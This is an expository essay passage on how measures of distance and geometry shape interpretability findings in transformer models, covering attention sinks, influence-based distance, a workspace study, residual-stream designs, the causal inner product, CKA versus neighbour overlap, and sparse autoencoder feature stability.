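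Even if the scores ignore how far apart tokens are, a token can lose influence as the text grows, because the attention weights must add up to 1 and more tokens share them. Suppose one token's score is 5 points higher than every other token's. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so this token gets 60% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, 1.5% in one of 10,000 and 0.015% in one of a million. To keep 60% among a million tokens, it would need a lead of about 14 points.

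Repeated attention has a different effect, which favours early tokens. Suppose every position in a three-token text gives equal weight to itself and all earlier positions. After three layers that pass on only these averages, the vector at the last position is 79% first token, 18% second token and 4% last token. The first token gains because every position can attend to it, while only the last position can attend to the last token. If each layer instead keeps half of the old stream and adds half of the average, the shares are 45%, 25% and 30%. The residual stream thus helps preserve a position's own information as information from other positions is added.

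In trained models, many attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) put a large share of their weight on the first token even when its content is irrelevant. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. One common explanation is that a head's weight has to go somewhere, even when no token is useful. High attention to a token is therefore weak evidence that its content influences the result. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats depth and position in the sequence as separate axes, so changing how layers use one another's outputs doesn't directly address attention sinks.

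Some recent models also restrict which earlier tokens a layer can attend to directly. In Kimi K3, only 24 of the 93 layers attend to the whole preceding text. The other 69 compress it into a fixed-size memory. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, the 24 layers no longer attend to the whole text. Raschka explains that a learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for each token to attend to, which would be about 0.2% of a million-token text. A token far back in the text can still be one step away, but only if this component selects it.

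*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that combine the stored information from several tokens into one entry. Some layers then select which of these entries to read, while others compress the text more heavily and read all the entries. The selecting layers also read a window of recent tokens without compression, so they read nearby text in detail and distant text through summaries. The blocks of neighbouring tokens play a role similar to the blocks of spins in Kadanoff's magnet.

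### Distance by influence

We can measure influence directly instead of inferring it from layers and positions. To do this, we change one activation slightly, run the rest of the model, and see how much another activation changes. The *Jacobian* $\partial h_{l',t'} / \partial h_{l,t}$ gives the effect of small changes, as a table of how each number in the later stream responds to each number in the earlier one. We can then define distance so that a stronger response means a shorter distance.

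A distance based on how much one activation influences another isn't a metric, because influence isn't symmetric. A later activation can't influence an earlier one within a single run. Influence also depends on the text. Suppose an activation raises a later one by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the activation has an effect in every text. Averaging the size of the effect avoids this problem, but no longer shows whether the activation consistently raises or lowers the later one.

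The measured distance also depends on the size of the change. If a feature appears in two places and either copy is enough on its own, changing one may have no effect, while changing both may have a large effect. A small change, a skipped layer and a deleted feature can therefore give different distances between the same two parts of a model.

The experiments by Csordás and colleagues also show that influence can differ greatly from hop distance. In one test, they skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen token and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. The wiring lets later tokens read most of the information from the second half in one step, but the model makes little use of it.

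### A shared workspace

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used average influence to look for information that a model makes widely available. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],$$

where the average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction in the stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Averaging is deliberate here, since the researchers wanted the general effect of a direction and not its use in one text.

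In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these directions carried meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. About 25 were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once.

To test whether the workspace has a special role, they split the model's vector for a concept into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The inside part held 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. Swapping the inside parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside parts at the same strength.

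Both parts are in the same layers and at the same token positions, so neither layer nor position can explain the difference. The units that are near or far may therefore have to be directions in the activations rather than whole activations.

Some of this result follows from the method, because the researchers chose directions that affect the model's output. Other tests depend less on that choice. The next MLP amplified workspace directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that relay these directions most strongly between positions. When they switched off those heads, the model reported a concept planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads caused no reduction.

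How long information lasts in the workspace can also depend more on changes of subject than on the number of tokens that have passed. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the workspace at any time. When the list was made of 20-word blocks, each on one category, words stayed throughout their block and disappeared within a few words of a change of category.

The workspace is a promising but incomplete candidate for a summary of what matters far away in a transformer. Removing its main contents severely harmed the model's performance on tasks that required several steps of unspoken reasoning, but the model could still make most ordinary next-word predictions, so other information also reaches the output. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate tool that may miss parts of the workspace,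 including in early layers.

### Do layers form nested Markov blankets?

In a standard transformer, the streams at all positions after one layer form a Markov blanket between the earlier and later layers, because the later layers have no other input. The stream at a single position isn't enough, since attention also uses the streams at other positions. The layers therefore form the kind of chain that the Telephone Theorem describes, in which the amount of information about the start eventually levels off.

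This chain is short, with only 93 blankets after the input in a model of Kimi K3's depth, and it usually has no noise. Apart from rounding, a layer loses information only if it turns two different inputs into the same output, and the residual stream makes this harder. Suppose a layer adds $f(x)$ to its input $x$, and any two different inputs $x$ and $y$ differ by more than $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ do. If $x + f(x) = y + f(y)$, then $x - y = f(y) - f(x)$, which is impossible unless $x = y$. Such a layer loses no information, so after any number of them the summary is still as large as the input.

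Trained layers don't have to meet this condition, and they seem to discard some details. Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B add vectors that partly oppose the existing stream, which they interpret as erasing features. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model mixtures of two country-name embeddings, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In early layers, the activation's position between the two countries followed the proportions. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it was nearly always close to one country or the other. Its position between them no longer showed the exact proportions, though other parts of the activation could still have contained them.

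Dividing the computation by token position instead of by layer doesn't give useful blankets either. With full attention, a blanket between past and future must contain the stored activations of every earlier token, so it never loses information about the first one. Layers with a fixed-size memory would allow a fixed-size blanket, but not if the model also contains full-attention layers.

### Changing the residual stream

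Recent designs change what these blankets contain. *Hyper-connections* replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, which layers can mix. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes them and the standard stream as different ways of storing information across layers. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduces a third design, also called attention residuals, in which each layer weights the outputs of earlier layers individually instead of reading their plain sum. A version that uses fewer resources adds up the outputs within blocks of layers, and later layers weight the block sums.

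The table shows how many vectors a blanket needs at each token position after 60 additions to the stream, counting attention and MLP separately.

| Design | What later layers can read | Vectors per position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | One sum | 1 |
| Hyper-connections with four streams | Four mixtures | 4 |
| Attention residuals in blocks of eight | The embedding, seven block sums and one unfinished sum | 9 |
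| Full attention residuals | The embedding and all 60 outputs | 61 |

With full attention residuals, every blanket contains all the earlier ones, so no information about the input can be lost. A search for the information that survives at great depth would therefore return everything. The learned weights may be more useful, because they show which earlier layers a given layer uses most. In the version by Luo and colleagues, which applies the weights to the changes made by earlier layers, the largest weight is typically about 0.6.

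Hyper-connections can behave more like the line of coloured bits. Xie and colleagues found that freely learned mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. Their version, mHC, therefore requires the mixing to preserve the average of the streams. For example, if two streams each keep 90% of themselves and take 10% from the other at every step, then after 20 steps their average is unchanged, but their difference has shrunk to about 1% of its original size. New additions can easily outweigh what remains of the difference, so the average is the better long-range summary. Real mixing varies with the layer and the input, and may preserve more of the difference.

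Some large models already use these designs. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, DeepSeek-V4 uses mHC, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified mHC with four streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most existing methods for interpreting transformers assume a single residual stream and don't carry over directly to models with several. Anyone comparing activations in those models also has to decide whether the parallel streams at one layer and position count as one place or several.

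## Do the concepts found in AI models depend on the measure of distance?

Wiring and influence show which activations can affect each other, but researchers who look for concepts in a model more often compare activations as points in space. They usually use cosine similarity, as for documents, and the result depends on the coordinates. The vector (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we triple the first coordinate of all three vectors, the similarities become 0.95 and 0.32, so the vector that was midway between the other two is now much closer to one of them.

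This is a problem only if the model could compute the same outputs in either set of coordinates.

### When does a model fix the angles?

If a layer only multiplies its input activations by weights and adds up the results, changing the weights can undo the tripling, as changing the user vectors did in the recommendation models of Steck and colleagues. Changing the weights can also undo any other invertible change of coordinates, so the outputs don't show which angles are right.

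Most transformers allow much less freedom in the residual stream, because each layer first normalizes what it reads, typically by dividing the vector by its length. After this step, (1, 0) is the same with or without the tripling, and so is (0, 1). But (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71) without the tripling and (0.95, 0.32) with it. Any change to the next weights that corrected this would give the wrong result for (1, 0) or (0, 1). Rotations don't cause this problem, because they leave lengths unchanged. Multiplying the whole stream by one number doesn't cause it either. Both also preserve cosine similarity, so angles in the residual stream of these models are at least well defined.

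Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that coordinates inside attention can also be rescaled without changing the model's output. An attention head scores an earlier position by multiplying a query vector by that position's key vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. Tripling a coordinate in every key has no effect on the scores if the same coordinate is divided by three in every query. But it can change the cosine similarity between two keys, so that similarity is not a property of the function that the model computes.

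Yao and colleagues also warn against comparing vectors that are used for different purposes. A *steering vector* is added to activations to change a model's behaviour, while a *probe* is a list of weights for reading a property from activations. If we triple the first coordinate of every activation, the steering vector (1, 1) has to become (3, 1) to have the same effect, but the probe (1, 1) has to become (1/3, 1) to give the same reading. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.6, even though each vector still works as it did before.

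### An inner product based on meaning

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model, where the probability of the next word $y$ after a text $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right).$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is a vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector for the word. Again, a change to the text vectors can cancel any invertible change to the word vectors, leaving the probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't determine the angles between word vectors. Normalization doesn't determine them either, because it comes before this step.

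They propose to choose the angles by meaning. Some concepts can vary independently, such as language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", and the directions for these concepts should be perpendicular. They also assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one such concept is uncorrelated with the value of another. This leads them to the *causal inner product*

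$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If we triple one coordinate of every word vector, its variance rises ninefold and the formula cancels the change. The choice isn't unique, though. The requirement leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers.

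In a test of the formula on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular. Adding enough of the male-to-female direction to the vector for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", but didn't change the relative probability of "king" and "King".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. The objection is serious because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.016. The editing test adds less evidence than it seems to, because at the last step the change in the log-odds between two words is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between the word vectors, which the test for perpendicular directions also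 measures. Editing an earlier layer would be a stronger test, but Park and colleagues didn't study earlier layers.

Some claims about a model's concepts don't depend on the inner product, which defines the angles between vectors. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. It can therefore be sound to claim that switching from English to French always moves the vector in the same direction, even if the claim that this direction is perpendicular to gender depends on the inner product.

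### Comparing two models

Two models may have different numbers of coordinates, and coordinate 5 of one need not correspond to coordinate 5 of the other. Researchers therefore give both models the same inputs and compare the relations between the resulting activations.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) does this for all pairs of inputs at once. For each model, we subtract the average activation vector and make a table $K$ of the products between every two inputs' vectors. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

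$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}.$$

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* uses much less information. For each input, we find the $k$ nearest other inputs in each of the two models and calculate the fraction that appear in both lists. We then average this fraction over all inputs.

For the three vectors at the start of this section, CKA between the original and tripled versions is 0.85, but by straight-line distance (1, 0) and (0, 1) both still have the middle vector as their nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, two models that agree on all distances also agree on all neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. A distortion that changes every distance but keeps their order leaves the neighbours unchanged, while CKA can fall close to zero.

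### Do more capable models become more alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared model of reality. In their best-known experiment, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They found that more capable language models had a higher nearest-neighbour overlap with the vision models.

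Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and corrected for two ways in which larger models can look more alike by chance. First, CKA between unrelated activations rises with the number of dimensions they occupy. By a formula from Shi and colleagues, two unrelated models have an average CKA of 0.10 on 1,024 inputs if each effectively uses 100 dimensions, and 0.39 if each effectively uses 400. Chance overlap among ten nearest neighbours is about 1% in both cases. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

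To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and redid the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero point at the score that only 5% of these results exceed, and rescaled the scores so that perfect agreement is still 1. For example, if this threshold is 0.3, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.29.

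The correction lowered CKA's correlation with language model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The distances to those neighbours didn't match across models, so Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which inputs are near each other.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may remove a real trend in CKA. The pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, even if a different pair is the best real match. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over vision models.

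| Language models | Best layers, uncorrected | Best layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance at the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The trends for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are weak evidence because each family had only three model sizes. Even so, the loss of the CKA trend no longer looks like a good reason to rule out global convergence.

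Their results also show that the treatment of a few extreme activation values can reverse the conclusion under both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues clipped these values before comparing models. With clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

### How near is a nearest neighbour?

Ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items but only 0.00007% of a collection of 15 million, so comparing them is a much stricter test in the larger collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between an image model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items. The overlap was stable when they increased the number of neighbours to keep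 it at 1% of the collection.

The paper gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a photograph of another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they don't match.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale. But a stricter test doesn't lower every score. In their experiment, the overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items, while the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the largest collections.

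Natural latents may explain this. If we treat an image and its caption as two blocks, the redundancy condition limits the latent to what we can learn from either one alone. We can usually tell from either that the subject is a car, but few captions describe the car's pose. So we should expect image and language models to agree on broad categories and differ on details.

Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions reduced the difference, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Agreement measured by CKA reached 83–92% of the level that vision models reach with each other, but agreement measured by the rank correlation of all distances reached only 51–58%. Missing information therefore probably does not fully explain the difference, and the two kinds of model seem to arrange some of the same details differently.

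### Grouping the neurons of one network

The measure of distance also affects how researchers divide up a single model. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues treated a network's neurons as a graph and divided it into clusters, linking the neurons by the network's weights in one version and by correlations between their activations in another. The researchers measured how important each cluster was for the network's performance and how consistently its neurons responded to features of the input. Even the clusters based only on weights were important and coherent by these measures.

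This is encouraging for both distances, but two groupings can pass the same tests and still differ. Weights and correlations also have different weaknesses. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but judged by its weights, the neuron is now much closer to its inputs and farther from its outputs. Its correlations with other neurons don't change. But two neurons that read the same input can be strongly correlated without any link between them, as in Morrell and colleagues' hidden-variable model.

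### Different features from the same distance

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and researchers hope that these directions correspond to concepts. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so the features it finds depend on how distance is measured. For example, if we triple the scale of one coordinate, errors in it count nine times as much.

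The features vary even when the geometry is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the reading weights and the output directions. The autoencoders for Pythia 160M had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them, while those for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 and shared 30%.

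Training more autoencoders didn't produce a complete list of features. When nine were trained from different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so they weren't all noise. An older type of autoencoder gave more stable features than the type used in the main experiments, and longer training also made features more stable.

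The concepts found also depend on the size of the list. Paulo and Belrose describe work by Leask and colleagues in which one feature of a small autoencoder was replaced by several narrower features in a large one. For example, a feature for punctuation might split into separate features for commas and question marks. A further autoencoder could break features down into more specific parts. As with clusters and communities, there may be several useful levels of detail and no single correct one.

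### Is the difference due to distance or to chance?

Two autoencoders trained with the same distance can learn different features because their random seeds differ, so a low overlap between autoencoders with different distances does not by itself show that the distance matters. To measure its effect, we need to train several seeds with each distance and compare the agreement within each distance with the agreement between distances. If autoencoders shared 42% of their features when they used the same distance and 40% when they used different ones, the distance would make little difference, but a drop to 10% would mean that it matters a lot.

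Shi and colleagues made this comparison under controlled conditions by training pairs of models with two different objectives on data from a simple artificial source. With up to 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs agreed on the order of all distances between eight test inputs. With 17 billion, 94 pairs agreed, because the additional data removed the disagreement due to chance. But the distances themselves still differed because of the objectives, even after rescaling and with a trillion examples.

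More data doesn't always remove the effect of the seed. Shi and colleagues also trained simple linear autoencoders, which can stretch their internal code and undo the stretching when they rebuild the input. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of autoencoders agreed closely on distances or neighbours at any finite amount of data. With a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Some of the researchers' predictions failed for larger image networks, which agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, so the results for these simple models may not hold for others.

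### Does agreement between models support natural abstractions?

If models with different designs and training data agree under several measures of distance, the most natural explanation is that they have learned structure that exists in the world. The evidence for this is currently strongest for broad categories. Image and language models agree on them in both small and large collections, as long as the number of neighbours compared grows with the collection.

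The agreement could also come from people, who chose which photographs to take and wrote the captions. Both kinds of model learn from data that people put on the internet, and Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling the captions corrects for agreement by chance, but it can't show whether the remaining agreement comes from the world or from human habits of describing it. Models trained on measurements that people didn't select or label would give a better test.

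Neither CKA nor nearest-neighbour overlap tests for mediation or redundancy, so a high score doesn't provide the translation guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell prove for natural latents. Agreement under only one measure is even weaker evidence.

### Reporting a concept found in a model

Anyone who claims to have found a concept in a model should name the blocks and the distance they used. For activations, this includes the layer, the token positions, any clipping or normalization, and the changes of coordinates that shouldn't affect the result. They should then repeat the analysis with other reasonable blocks and distances, and with several seeds for each.

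Finally, they should change the proposed concept inside the model and check that the behaviour changes as expected. This kind of test can also depend on geometry. Yao and colleagues discuss an earlier study of how models refuse requests, which added a vector to the activations in one experiment and removed its direction in another. Unlike adding a vector, removing a direction requires a choice of how to measure angles, because we keep only the part of the activations that is perpendicular to it. If we remove the direction (1, 1) from (1, 0), we get (0.5, −0.5). If we first triple the first coordinate, then remove the same direction, which is now (3, 1), and convert the result back, we get (0.1, −0.9).

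A good test therefore compares a change with others of the same strength, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped the parts of a concept inside and outside the workspace. A feature that appears with only one seed can still pass such a test and be useful for controlling the model, but it is unlikely to be a concept that other models share.
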